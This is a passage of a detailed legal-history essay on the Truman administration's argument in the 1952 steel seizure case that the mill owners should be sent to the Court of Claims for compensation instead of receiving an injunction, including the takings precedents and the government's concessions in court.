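# Damages instead of an injunction: the government's remedial arguments in the 1952 steel seizure case

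## The seizure, the lawsuits and the rules for injunctions

The steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, began during the Korean War, when President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop them. The companies sued, and in 1952 the United States Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to give the order. Lawyers remember the case mostly for what the justices wrote about presidential power, but the government also had a defence that did not depend on Truman having that power. Its lawyers argued that even if the seizure's legality was doubtful, no court should order Sawyer out of the mills, because the owners could claim money instead.

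### The dispute over wages and prices

The steelworkers' contracts ran until 31 December 1951. On 1 November their union, the United Steelworkers of America, gave notice that it wanted better pay and conditions in the next contracts, but the talks that followed produced no agreement. The two sides had limited room to settle because the government was holding down wages and prices to contain wartime inflation. In a statement on 22 December, Truman explained that the Wage Stabilization Board would consider what raise the workers should get, and a separate Office of Price Stabilization would decide whether the companies could charge more for steel to cover it (Truman Library, 1951).

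Truman sent the dispute to the wage board the same day. He wrote to its chairman that both sides owed it to the public to keep working while the board had the case (Truman, 1951). The union put off its strike. On 20 March 1952 the board recommended an average raise of 13¼ cents an hour for that year, and another 2½ cents in January 1953 if the union signed an 18-month contract. It also recommended better holiday and Sunday pay and a form of union shop (a rule that employees must join the union). The union accepted the recommendations, but the companies refused them.

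The main obstacle to a settlement was the price of steel. In a radio address on 8 April, Truman said that the companies were making about $19.50 on every ton, that the board's package would cost them $4 or $5 a ton, and that they wanted to charge $12 a ton more (Truman Library, 1952). The industry replied that it had never demanded $12 and that this was what the package would eventually cost it. On 4 April the union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April, and the mills had begun to bank their furnaces.

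Congress had already provided a procedure for such strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The President could appoint a board of inquiry and, after it reported, ask a court to postpone the strike for 80 days. Truman told his listeners that this procedure would not help. He said the mills would be shut for the week or two the board needed, and the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for 99 days.

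### What Sawyer took

Truman signed Executive Order 10340 on 8 April, a few hours before the strike was to begin. He relied on his authority under the Constitution and laws generally and as Commander in Chief, not on any particular statute. Justice Black (1952) printed the order as an appendix to his opinion for the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Sawyer was to take any plants and property he thought necessary for national defence, keep them running, and return them when he judged that the need had passed. Unless he directed otherwise, the managements would carry on, collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and the companies could keep paying dividends. But Sawyer was also to "determine and prescribe terms and conditions of employment", so he could grant the union its raise out of the companies' funds. None of the order's seven paragraphs provided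 for paying the owners.

Sawyer acted that night. The Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) reprints his Order No. 1 and the accompanying telegram. He took possession of the plants and the companies' "franchises, rights, funds and other assets", except coal and metal mines and certain railroads. He appointed the president of each company "Operating Manager for the United States". The telegram called on each president, as a loyal and patriotic citizen, to fly the flag, post a notice that the United States had taken possession, keep separate books for the period of government operation, and otherwise carry on as before.

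So the same people ran the same mills the next morning, but in law they now did so for the government and under Sawyer's supervision. Throughout the litigation, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from this arrangement. The government could point out that hardly anything had changed, and the companies that Sawyer could change anything he liked. The government's own Supreme Court brief, the *Brief for Petitioner*, recounts that by 21 April Sawyer was saying publicly that he thought he should start to consider new terms of employment.

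### The court orders

The companies' lawyers began looking for a judge on the night of 8 April. They sued Sawyer, not Truman or the United States. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, but a court may order an individual official to stop doing something that no law allows him to do. The government objected that an injunction against Sawyer would in effect be an injunction against the President. The first judge to hold a hearing gave this objection some weight, but the second rejected it on the ground that nobody had sued the President.

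The orders came in this sequence:

- 8 April, at night: Judge Bastian of the federal District Court in Washington declined to act until the government had notice.
- 9 April: Judge Holtzoff (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, refused temporary restraining orders to the three companies that had asked for them.
- 29 April: after two days of argument the previous week, Judge Pine (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, found the seizure illegal and announced that he would grant preliminary injunctions. The union's members walked out at once.
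- 30 April: Pine signed the injunctions and refused to stay them. The Court of Appeals, with all nine judges sitting, stayed them the same day by five votes to four.
- 1 May: by the same vote, the Court of Appeals refused to attach a condition to its stay for the companies' protection.
- 2 May: the majority, Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues (1952), in *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co. et al. and Nine Other Cases*, gave its reasons. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to take the case without waiting for a full appeal, and the union called off its strike.
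- 3 May: the justices agreed to review the case. Their order, the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), kept Pine's injunctions on hold, on condition that Sawyer change no term of employment unless the companies and the union both agreed. Justices Burton and Frankfurter would have let the Court of Appeals hear the case first.
- 12 and 13 May: the justices heard argument.
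- 2 June: the Supreme Court affirmed Pine's judgment, six to three.

Pine's injunctions therefore never got the companies their mills back while the case was pending. Sawyer held the mills for just under eight weeks. On 2 June Truman ordered their return, and the union struck the same day. In a message to Congress on 10 June (Truman Library, 1952), he reported this and asked for a statute that would let him seize the mills again. The Senate rejected the request, 47 to 32.

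The condition in the 3 May order shows that there was an option between returning the mills and leaving Sawyer free to act as he chose. The largest company, United States Steel, had asked Pine for nearly the same thing, an order forbidding only changes in the terms of employment. Pine refused because such an order would have implied that the rest of the seizure might be valid. United States Steel then returned to its original request and got the same injunction as the other companies.

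### Injunctions and equity

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can fine or jail a person who disobeys. A temporary restraining order lasts a few days at most, until the judge can hold a proper hearing. A preliminary injunction lasts until the end of the case, and a permanent injunction is part of the final judgment. A stay suspends a court's order while a higher court reviews it. The steel case reached the Supreme Court at the preliminary stage, on sworn written statements, without a trial.

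The power to grant injunctions belongs to equity. For centuries the ordinary English courts mostly awarded money, and a separate court, the Chancery, helped people for whom money was not enough. American federal courts combined the two jobs long ago, but their judges kept the old boundary as a rule of restraint and still ask first whether money would be enough. The rule also has a practical basis. A defendant who has to pay damages can continue what he was doing, but a defendant under an injunction must stop. A preliminary injunction makes him stop before the case has been tried, and the judge may turn out to be wrong, so the plaintiff normally posts a bond to cover the defendant's losses from a mistaken order. The Supreme Court record shows that Pine required a bond of $100 for an injunction that the government expected to shut down the steel industry.

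A plaintiff can therefore be right about the law and still not get an injunction. On 9 April, Holtzoff called the injunction a drastic remedy and wrote that a plaintiff must show both that the act was illegal and that an injunction was needed. A judge hearing a motion for an injunction in 1952 had four questions to consider. No rule fixed their order or weight, and none of the steel opinions sets them out as a formal test.

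Courts considered whether the challenged action was likely to be legal because they had little reason to stop something that would probably prove lawful. The judges in the steel case approached this question differently. Holtzoff thought the question of presidential power too momentous to settle in a day and left it open. Pine took it first, reached what he called a "fixed conclusion" that the seizure was illegal, and doubted whether he needed to weigh anything else. Edgerton and his colleagues thought there was at least a serious question whether Pine was right. The starting point mattered a good deal, since a judge who begins with legality and finds the seizure illegal will be reluctant to leave the defendant in possession.

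Whether there is an adequate remedy at law and whether an injury is irreparable are different questions, though they are easy to confuse. To decide the first, a judge looks for another lawsuit that would end in sufficient payment. To decide the second, the judge considers whether money, even paid in full, would make good the harm. A company might have a sound claim against a defendant who can pay and still lose something that can't be priced, such as a trade secret. Or its losses might be easy to price, but the defendant might be unable to pay them. United States Steel said that Sawyer personally could hardly pay a judgment of many millions of dollars. Black thought the two questions "closely related, if not identical" in this case, since the government rested its position on both largely on the claim that the companies could recover in the Court of Claims.

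To balance the hardships, the judge compares the harm the plaintiff would suffer without the injunction with the harm the defendant would suffer under it, and also considers the public interest. The public interest matters little in most private lawsuits. But in the steel case, the government filed sworn statements from the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and other officials about what would happen if the mills stopped.

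### Takings and the Court of Claims

The money the government had in mind was compensation for a taking. The United States may acquire or occupy private property without the owner's consent, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". Temporary occupation also counts as a taking. In 1951, in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, the Supreme Court had held the government liable for its wartime possession of a coal mine, although, as Pine noted, the legality of that seizure was not in issue.

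A right to compensation is worth little to an owner who cannot sue for it, and the United States can be sued only with its consent. Congress consented to this kind of claim in the Tucker Act of 1887, which lets people sue the United States for money on claims founded on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or a contract. In 1952 an owner with a large claim took it to the Court of Claims in Washington, which could award money but could not order Sawyer to leave a steel mill. A company therefore had to sue Sawyer in the District Court to get its mill back, and the United States in the Court of Claims to get paid. In effect, the government wanted the District Court to send the companies to the Court of Claims.

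This argument worked only if the Court of Claims would award compensation, which depended on the kind of taking. An official might follow the wrong procedure in taking property that Congress had authorized him to take, or the taking might be unauthorized because Congress had given him no power to take the property at all. The companies said that Sawyer's seizure was unauthorized, and in 1952 it was far from clear that an owner could recover anything from the United States for such a taking.

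### The ruling and the four remedial arguments

The companies won on the main question. Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it had called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, while drafting the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizure in emergencies like this one. Black wrote that keeping a labour dispute from stopping production by taking private property was a job for the nation's lawmakers, and that the President could not do it as Commander in Chief or under his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The official summary in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* lists separate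 opinions by all five justices who voted with Black, and a dissent by Chief Justice Vinson, joined by Justices Reed and Minton.

Black gave the question of remedy a single paragraph, and in it he did not mention the public interest at all. The government had spent far more effort on it. In the *Brief for Petitioner* it made four arguments against the injunctions, none of which required the Court to find the seizure lawful:

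1. The companies had an adequate remedy at law. They could sue the United States for just compensation in the Court of Claims, and the government's lawyers had promised not to dispute that court's jurisdiction.
2. The companies had shown no irreparable injury, and it was doubtful that they would suffer any damage.
3. Whatever injury they did suffer, the injury to the public from an injunction, and from the steel shutdown that would follow, was greater.
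4. Because Pine could have refused the injunctions on these grounds alone, he should not have decided the constitutional question.

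## Whether the companies could sue for compensation

The companies' main complaint was that no law allowed Sawyer to take their mills. If they proved this, it was doubtful that they could get compensation from the Court of Claims instead of an injunction. The Supreme Court had written more than once that the United States owes no compensation for property an official takes without authority, because the taking is the official's own wrong.

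The government's argument risked being circular. The government wanted the courts to avoid ruling on the President's constitutional powers because the companies could get compensation. But if they could get it only for an authorized seizure, a court would have to examine those powers to decide whether compensation was available. The government's lawyers saw this problem and tried to show in the *Brief for Petitioner* that the companies could sue for compensation whether or not Truman had the power he claimed. They relied on two statutes in which Congress had already allowed seizures of this kind, a series of recent Court of Claims decisions, and a clause of the Tucker Act about executive regulations.

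### Why authority mattered

The Tucker Act covered claims founded on the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a contract, as well as claims for damages in other cases "not sounding in tort". A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as trespass. An official who occupies a steel mill with no right to be there looks very much like a trespasser, and Congress had kept trespass suits out of the Court of Claims.

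Since the 1880s owners had got around this by suing on an implied promise. The courts reasoned that when the government takes property that it has the power to take, it must mean to pay for it as the Constitution requires. But an official whom Congress has not authorized to take the property can hardly make a promise that commits the Treasury to paying for it.

The Supreme Court applied this reasoning strictly in *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a dispute over a basement. In 1900 the Secretary of the Interior rented a building in Washington for the Civil Service Commission, at $4,000 for the year, "except the basement thereof". The commission moved into the basement anyway and was still there five years later. The owners wanted $6,000 a year for the whole building, which the Court of Claims found to be about what it was worth. The Secretary asked Congress for that amount, but Congress appropriated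 $4,000 a year and later $4,500. The owners took the money, complained that it was too little, and sued for another $9,000.

The owners lost. Justice Harlan pointed out that federal law forbade departments to spend more than Congress had appropriated, or to rent a building in Washington until Congress had voted money for the rent. The Secretary could not avoid those limits by letting the commission occupy the space and leaving the owners to sue on an implied contract. The owners also argued that they did not need a contract, since the Fifth Amendment itself required payment. Harlan called this argument "ingenious" but unsound. He wrote that the duty to compensate binds the government, and that an official who takes property without authority from Congress, given "expressly or by necessary implication", is not acting as the government. The owners' remedy was to ask Congress for the money.

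Ten years later the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the rule in *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), a case that the owner won. The company sued over a mining claim near Nome, Alaska, which the army had occupied for troop quarters. Congress had given the Secretary of War the power to take land for that purpose, but the general who took it had no such power. The Court held that the general had committed a tort, and that the government became liable only when the Secretary approved what he had done. This helped the company, which had sued one day before the six-year time limit would have run out, counting from the date it gave for the taking. If the general had been authorized, the six years would have started earlier and the company would have sued too late.

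The government had some basis for saying that these precedents were narrower than they looked. In *Hooe*, Congress had set an explicit limit on the Secretary. In the Alaska case, the Court was mostly deciding when a time limit began, and it later described the case as resting on special facts. But Harlan had written that an official needs authority from Congress, not just that he must avoid breaking an explicit limit. Sawyer therefore needed that authority, or the government had to find a reason why he did not.

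### The two seizure statutes and *Hurley v. Kincaid*

The government's most careful argument accepted the rule about authority and claimed that the steel seizure satisfied it. The companies' complaints had mentioned two statutes under which the President could take steel plants. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed him to place a defence order with a manufacturer and to seize the plant if the manufacturer refused or failed to fill the order. Section 201 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed him to acquire property whenever he thought it necessary for national defence. He could requisition movable property, but he had to use condemnation, a lawsuit in which a court transfers the property and sets the price, to acquire land and buildings or their temporary use. The court could not order the occupier to give up possession until the government had filed a declaration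 of taking and deposited its estimate of the compensation.

Truman had followed neither procedure. His lawyers argued that Congress had still authorized "a taking by the President", even if it had not provided for this method, because he had acted for the same purpose as section 201 and in the conditions it was meant for. The original 1950 act had also allowed the President to requisition land and buildings. In 1951, at the request of the Department of Justice, Congress required condemnation instead, for reasons that the government described as convenience, efficiency and traditional practice. The government argued that Congress had not meant to make such property harder to get.

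The government next had to show that an owner could still collect compensation when it skipped the proper procedure. There were plenty of examples, and in many of them government engineers had built a dam or levee without condemning the land it would flood. The owner could then sue for compensation, and the engineers' failure to go to court first did not defeat the claim. The Supreme Court had explained in *Jacobs v. United States* (1933) that the right to compensation came from the Fifth Amendment and did not depend on the form of the lawsuit.

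The case that the government called "directly controlling" also concerned flooding, but the flood had not yet happened. In 1928 Congress adopted a plan to protect the Mississippi valley. The plan would raise most of the levees by about three feet but leave a stretch at the head of the Boeuf Basin, west of the river, at its existing height. In a great flood the excess water would pour over that stretch and run south between new guide levees, ten to twenty miles apart. The flow into the basin might reach 1,250,000 cubic feet a second, compared with the record of an estimated 450,000 in 1927.

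Kincaid had a 160-acre farm inside this channel, 125 miles below the point where the water would enter. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932) recounts, he sued in June 1929, two days before the War Department was to receive bids for the guide levees. No levee would stand on his land. He complained that the government was turning the farm into a floodway without first condemning it, and that the plan's announcement alone had made it impossible to sell the land or borrow against it. He valued the farm at $9,000. The government answered that the plan would protect his farm better than before, so it was taking nothing and had nothing to condemn. The District Court disagreed and stopped the work in the Boeuf Basin until the government bought or condemned the right to flood the farm. The court of appeals affirmed.

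The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brandeis saw no need to decide whether the plan was a taking, or whether the statute required condemnation first. If it was a taking, Kincaid could sue under the Tucker Act and recover the same amount he would have received in a condemnation case. Any illegality lay only in the failure to pay him, and the Fifth Amendment did not require payment in advance. He therefore had a "plain, adequate and complete remedy at law" and was not entitled to an injunction.

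Kincaid's case closely resembles the steel case. According to the *Brief for Petitioner*, the flood statutes also called for a deposit before the government took possession, yet the Court had refused to hold up the work for lack of one. If Kincaid could not insist on a deposit, it is hard to see why United States Steel could. The government concluded from the decision that a court should ask only whether the owner could go to the Court of Claims, not whether officials had followed the statutory procedure.

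But Brandeis relied on Kincaid's concession that the flood act was valid and allowed the defendants to take his land. He wrote that Kincaid could recover "since the validity of the Act and the authority of the defendants are conceded". The steel companies made no similar concession about Sawyer in 1952.

The *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, the steel companies' joint brief of 1952, argued that an owner can sue for compensation when a statute authorizes the taking and the official merely gets the procedure wrong, but not when the taking is "utterly devoid of authority", because the illegality he complains of then also defeats his claim for money. On this view, Kincaid had disputed only when he would be paid. The companies added that Sawyer's lawyers had drawn much the same distinction in the District Court, where they described a procedural failure as an illegality that did not go to the essence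 of the taking.

Kincaid's position also differed from the companies' in a way that matters more for the adequacy of the remedy. Brandeis sent him to a lawsuit that he might well lose, since the government denied that it was taking his land. This helps the government, because it shows that a remedy can be adequate without being certain. But if Kincaid lost because there was no taking, then the government had owed him neither payment nor a condemnation suit. A steel company that lost in the Court of Claims because Sawyer had no authority would go unpaid precisely because the seizure was illegal.

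The remaining question was whether the steel seizure counted as authorized. The government defined authority very broadly. In effect, it argued that once Congress had let the President take this kind of property for this kind of purpose, every later seizure for that purpose was authorized, whatever conditions Congress had attached. That rule is generous and perhaps sensible for deciding whether to pay owners, but if courts also used it to refuse injunctions, an owner could never hold the government to the conditions. Congress had required a deposit before an owner lost possession of his plant, yet under this rule he could only sue for the money afterwards. *Hurley* already went some way in this direction, but the engineers in that case were at least carrying out the flood act, while Truman was not carrying out section 18 or section 201.

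Some of the conditions were substantive. Section 18 allowed the President to seize a manufacturer's plant only if the manufacturer had failed to fill an order, so it did not reach a manufacturer that had filled its orders, even if the government followed the correct procedure. Section 201 suited the government better because the President could start the process on his own judgment of what defence required.

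In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Black considered the President's power and found no act of Congress that expressly authorized the seizure and none from which such a power could "fairly be implied". That test is very close to the one in *Hooe*, and the seizure failed it. Black also wrote that he did not understand the government to be relying on statutory authorization. The government's position was awkward because it claimed that the statutes made compensation payable for the seizure, but not that they made the seizure lawful.

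The government's argument that Congress had authorized a taking came closer than its other arguments about compensation to avoiding circular reasoning. Whether Congress had done so is a question of statutory interpretation, so if it had, a court could have sent the companies to the Court of Claims without deciding anything about the President's constitutional powers.

### Whether the courts had stopped asking about authority

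The government also suggested that the rule itself might be losing force. Its lawyers wrote that it "may also be the case" that the Court of Claims could award compensation even if no statute allowed the President to take property. They conceded that judges had often said or assumed otherwise, but thought that the reach of the rule had not been "crystallized" and that recent courts cared less about whether the taking was authorized than about whether the government had actually received the property.

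The government took some of its best quotations from disputes over gold mines. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, and the owners sued for compensation. In *Oro Fino Consolidated Mines v. United States*, the Court of Claims remarked that the government could not avoid paying for property it had taken and kept by pleading that it lacked authority to take it. The court made a similar remark about unconstitutional regulations in *Idaho Maryland Mines Corp. v. United States* on 6 May 1952, after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the steel case. According to the government, the Court of Claims had also "strongly intimated" in *Foster v. United States* that an owner could sue whenever the United States kept his property for its own use.

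These remarks only weakly support telling a company that it has an adequate remedy, although it does seem shabby for the government to keep the benefit of property and then plead its own lack of authority to avoid paying. In the gold-mine quotations, the court was discussing what would follow if the order had amounted to a taking. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered the same order in 1958, in a case that included the Idaho Maryland company, it held that the order had not taken the mines. And in 1952 the Court of Claims could not overrule *Hooe*, even if it disliked the result.

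The government therefore looked for signs of change in the Supreme Court as well, comparing two cases about military activity over private land. In *Portsmouth Co. v. United States* (1922), the army had fired guns across the plaintiff's property, and the Court said that the owner had to show that the people responsible had authority. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military aircraft had flown low and often over the plaintiff's land, and the Court awarded compensation without discussing whether anybody had authorized the flights. The companies answered that the Civil Aeronautics Act had authorized them. The Court may well have said nothing about authority because nobody needed to argue about it.

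Two other decisions had the same weakness. In both, the Supreme Court read the Tucker Act as protecting people whose property the government had taken under the Trading with the Enemy Act, because the remedy in that act might be too narrow for them. The Court certainly wanted owners to have a remedy. But Congress had authorized those takings, so the decisions do not show whether owners can sue for compensation when it has not.

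Both sides claimed support from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949). The War Assets Administration, which sold surplus property after the war, had sold a company some coal, then refused to deliver it and agreed to sell it to somebody else. The company asked for an injunction against the agency's head. The Supreme Court held that he had acted within his authority, so his action was the government's own and the government's immunity barred the suit. The company could sue the United States for breach of contract in the Court of Claims.

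The government quoted a footnote from the decision in which the Court said that, where an official has taken property, "the availability of a suit for compensation" defeats a claim that he has violated the Fifth Amendment. The companies quoted a different footnote, in which the Court said the coal buyer's contract suit could succeed only if the official had acted within his authority.

The two footnotes are consistent, and read together they favour the companies. The United States is responsible only for what an official does within his authority, so an owner can sue it for money over an authorised act but cannot enjoin the official. If the act is unauthorised, the owner can enjoin the official but has no claim on the Treasury. The government was asking the courts to refuse the companies an injunction before anyone had settled whether Sawyer had authority. If he turned out to have none, the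 companies might have had neither remedy.

The footnote that the government quoted also addresses a narrower complaint than the one the companies made. An owner who complains only that the government took his property without paying has no complaint once he can get paid. But the companies also said that the President had no power to take the mills. The *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* argues that the government must satisfy both the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and its guarantee of compensation. It quotes *Catlin v. United States* (1945), in which the Supreme Court doubted that Congress could constitutionally make an owner accept the price for his property with no way to question the taking. *Catlin* concerned a permanent transfer of ownership, which the steel seizure was not, but the argument that a taking must be lawful as well as compensated does not depend on how long the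 government holds the property.

The government's last argument about compensation concerned the purpose of the rule that owners are not paid for unauthorized takings. The *Brief for Petitioner* says the rule is meant to keep officials from violating express prohibitions by Congress, and perhaps also to stop minor officials from seizing property unnecessarily, for personal reasons or in collusion with an owner. The government argued that neither purpose applied, since Congress had not forbidden what Truman did and the President is not a minor official.

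The point about minor officials is fair, since nobody thought that Truman and the steel industry were conspiring to make the government pay. The claim that Congress had not forbidden the seizure is much weaker. Justice Frankfurter argued in his separate opinion that when Congress refused to put a general seizure power into the Taft-Hartley Act, it withheld that power as clearly as if it had done so expressly. If he was right, *Hooe* covers the steel seizure even on the government's preferred narrow reading, which applies when an official violates a limit set by Congress.

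The companies thought the rule also helped restrain officials. If the government had to pay for every unauthorized seizure, and courts refused injunctions for that reason, officials could take what they liked at the Treasury's expense. The owner would lose his property, and the public would lose money that Congress had never agreed to spend. Oddly, to keep their injunction, the companies had to argue that the government would owe them nothing under the Fifth Amendment for taking their mills illegally.

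### Claims founded on a regulation

The Tucker Act covered claims founded on "any regulation of an executive department", and the government pointed out that the Act did not say the regulation had to be valid. Truman's order directed Sawyer to take the mills and, according to the government, contemplated that the owners would receive just compensation. The companies could therefore base their claim on the order. The government's lawyers concluded that the Court of Claims "would appear to have full jurisdiction" even if the Constitution gave Truman no power to issue the order.

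This was the neatest of the government's arguments, because under it the companies could claim compensation whether or not the seizure order was constitutional. It also let the government distinguish a President who acts by formal order from a subordinate who takes over someone's basement without one.

The argument that the companies' claim would be founded on a regulation is fairly weak. Such a claim would ordinarily rest on a provision in the regulation that calls for payment, and Truman's order contained none, so the government had to read one into it. It is also not obvious that an order of the President is a "regulation of an executive department". Sawyer's Order No. 1 fits that description better, but it did not offer to pay the owners either.

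The larger problem is the reasoning in *Hooe*. The owners there also relied on plain words in the Tucker Act, those covering claims founded on the Constitution, but Harlan held that no such claim exists unless a valid act of Congress authorizes it. It would be strange if an official who could not create a claim against the Treasury by occupying a building could create one by first signing an order to occupy it. The *Brief for Petitioner* cites no case in which an owner recovered on an invalid regulation under this clause.

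### The Federal Tort Claims Act

The government's first and simpler answer was the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for many torts committed by its employees. If an illegal seizure is a tort, this looks like the natural statute to use. According to the *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, government counsel suggested to Pine that the companies could sue under the act, and conceded at the same point in the argument that a suit in the Court of Claims assumed a lawful seizure.

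If both statements were correct, the companies could recover in the Court of Claims for a lawful seizure or under the Tort Claims Act for an unlawful one. Pine would not have needed to know whether the seizure was lawful, because the companies would be compensated either way.

But the Tort Claims Act had an exception that fitted the steel case almost exactly. The act does not cover a claim based on what a government employee does, with due care, in executing a statute or regulation, "whether or not such statute or regulation be valid". Sawyer had seized the mills to execute a presidential order, so the exception applied even if the order was invalid. The companies also argued that the act did not reach Sawyer at all, because it covers only employees acting within the scope of their office, and illegally seizing steel mills was outside the scope of his.

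Pine (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, agreed that the exception ruled out such a suit, and cited two 1949 decisions of a federal court in Iowa. The government did not pursue the point in the Supreme Court. In the *Brief for Petitioner*, in a footnote to the argument about regulations, the government's lawyers presented the exception as the converse of the Tucker Act. They argued that Congress had excluded claims about invalid regulations from the tort statute, and that the Tucker Act's general words about regulations could cover them.

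The contrast can just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Congress had said so expressly when it wanted the validity of a regulation not to matter, and it had not done so in the Tucker Act. Congress also did not have to provide compensation for every wrong by the government, and Harlan had told the owners in *Hooe* that no statute provided it for theirs.

Losing the Tort Claims Act weakened the government's case more than the footnote suggests, because it was the only statute under which the companies might have recovered damages on the ground that the seizure was wrongful. Without it, the government had to argue that the Court of Claims could award compensation for both lawful and unlawful seizures, which was not what its counsel had told Pine.

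### What Pine, Black and Douglas made of it

Pine addressed compensation last, in a few lines, after finding the seizure illegal. He wrote that the records showed money would be an inadequate remedy. He also wrote that the companies could not recover on an implied contract because the seizure was "unauthorized by law", and cited *Hooe* and the Alaska case for this point. He did not discuss *Hurley*, the two seizure statutes or the clause about regulations.

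Pine concluded that the companies could not recover compensation because he had already decided that Sawyer had no authority. A judge who began with the remedy, as the government wanted, would not have had that premise. The government correctly complained that Pine had reversed the normal order. As Pine understood the law, however, he had to decide whether Sawyer had authority before he could decide whether the companies could recover.

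Black was more careful and left open whether the companies could recover in the Court of Claims. He wrote that earlier cases had "cast doubt on the right to recover" there for property that officials had taken unlawfully, and cited *Hooe* and the Alaska case. He then cited two pages of *Larson* with "But see", the signal lawyers use for contrary authority. The government had cited a footnote on the first of those pages to support its view that *Hooe* was only about an explicit limit set by Congress. So Black seems to have thought that the government's reading had some merit. The next sentence of his opinion gave a separate reason for rejecting the government's position, that the companies' losses would be hard or impossible to measure.

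Justice Douglas, in a concurring opinion, connected compensation to authority in a different way. *Justice Douglas on Public Purpose and Federal Eminent Domain in Youngstown* (Blackman, 2015) quotes the start of his argument, where he had "no doubt" that the federal government could condemn a factory or a whole industry to promote industrial peace, but said it had a duty to pay for whatever it took. Douglas concluded that only the branch with the power to pay for a seizure can authorize it, or make it lawful after the President has carried it out. Only Congress can raise revenue, so the seizure was unlawful until Congress did one or the other.

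Douglas concluded from the companies' right to compensation that the President could not order the seizure without Congress, since he had no means of paying it, whereas the government had argued from the same right that the courts could leave the seizure in place. Douglas's reasoning also explains why *Hooe* matters. If an official could create a constitutional debt by seizing property, he could spend public money that Congress had never voted, and Congress would have to pay or violate the Fifth Amendment.

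Treating the Tucker Act as advance approval of whatever the President might seize assumes that the Act covers unauthorized takings, which was the point in dispute. Congress had arguably agreed to pay, in general terms, when it passed the Act, since it does not vote on the price of every flooded farm before the engineers start work. But in the flood cases Congress had approved the project, and with it the likelihood of having to pay for some land.

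Black's "doubt" was mostly enough to defeat the argument that the companies had an adequate remedy at law. Brandeis had been able to call Kincaid's remedy "plain" because Kincaid conceded the officials' authority. The government's lawyers thought the companies' remedy was just as plain and called their right to sue "indisputable", but they relied on the two seizure statutes, and that argument failed under Black's own reading of what Congress had authorized. For a taking that no statute authorized, they wrote only that the Court of Claims "may" have jurisdiction and that the reach of the rule about authority was unsettled. Wrongly refusing an injunction would also have been worse than wrongly granting one. If a court refused the injunction because it expected the Court of Claims to pay, and the Court of Claims then followed *Hooe*, the companies would have lost control of their mills without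 compensation.

The government had a reply in *Hurley* itself. Brandeis had added in a footnote that even where the remedy at law is "less clear and adequate", a court should be cautious about an injunction that might seriously obstruct important public business, and should grant one only on a clear showing that it is needed to prevent irreparable injury. On that view, doubt about the remedy stops the government from winning outright, but the owner still has to prove the injury. Black's sentence about losses that nobody could measure therefore mattered more than its place after the sentence about doubt suggests.

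A harder objection is that the Supreme Court's own cases had created the doubt, so the Court could have removed it. It could have held that the United States must pay for any seizure a President orders, told the companies to collect in the Court of Claims, and never reached the limits of presidential power. The government's promise not to contest such a suit would have made this easier. But the Court would have had to limit or overrule *Hooe* and hold that a President can put the Treasury in debt without Congress. That would itself have been a major constitutional ruling about the President and Congress, and it would have favoured the President, whose powers the Court was supposedly avoiding. Congress could have settled the matter more easily by amending the Tucker Act to cover unauthorized takings. If it had done so before 1952, Black would have had to rely entirely on the difficulty of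 measuring the companies' losses.

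## The government's promise not to contest a compensation suit

The government answered the doubts about the Court of Claims by promising not to argue there that Sawyer had lacked authority, an argument only the United States had a reason to make. The *Brief for Petitioner* said that this "formal concession", repeated in three courts, should be enough for "such a practical matter" as an injunction.

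If a judge accepted the government's promise not to contest a compensation suit, he could disregard the earlier cases and ask only whether the Department of Justice would keep it. But the terms of the promise changed between April and May, and it was doubtful whether government lawyers had the authority to make it.

### What the government told Judge Holtzoff

At the hearing on 9 April, Holtzoff himself suggested that the companies could recover damages from the government for an illegal seizure. According to the printed record, Thomas Patton, Republic Steel's general counsel, had said that the companies' claim in that case would be against Sawyer personally, and that he doubted Sawyer could pay. Holtzoff asked whether they could sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act instead. Patton thought they might have some trouble with that.

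After lunch Bruce Bromley, for Bethlehem Steel, made the two objections that the companies later put in their brief, about the scope of Sawyer's office and the exception for regulations. Holtzoff, who had helped draft the act, disagreed with both. He said a department store is liable for its driver's negligence even though it never authorized him to be negligent. He also thought a regulation had to be general, so an order to do one particular thing did not count. Bromley had found no decision on this, which did not surprise him because he thought Congress had passed the act to protect people from mail trucks.

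Holmes Baldridge, the Assistant Attorney General, then argued for Sawyer. He called the seizure a legal taking under the President's inherent powers, for which the Fifth Amendment required compensation. To avoid ambiguity, Holtzoff asked whether the government conceded that the companies could sue for compensation in the Court of Claims. Baldridge said it did. When Holtzoff asked about an illegal seizure, Baldridge conceded that the companies could sue for damages under the Tort Claims Act.

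The companies now seemed to have a remedy either way, but the concession had a serious gap, because their right to compensation depended on what kind of taking the seizure was. Holtzoff soon returned to his understanding that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, only under an act of Congress. Baldridge replied that the government did not go so far as to call the seizure a taking under that power. Holtzoff asked what other kind of legal taking there was, and Baldridge said he was not prepared to answer.

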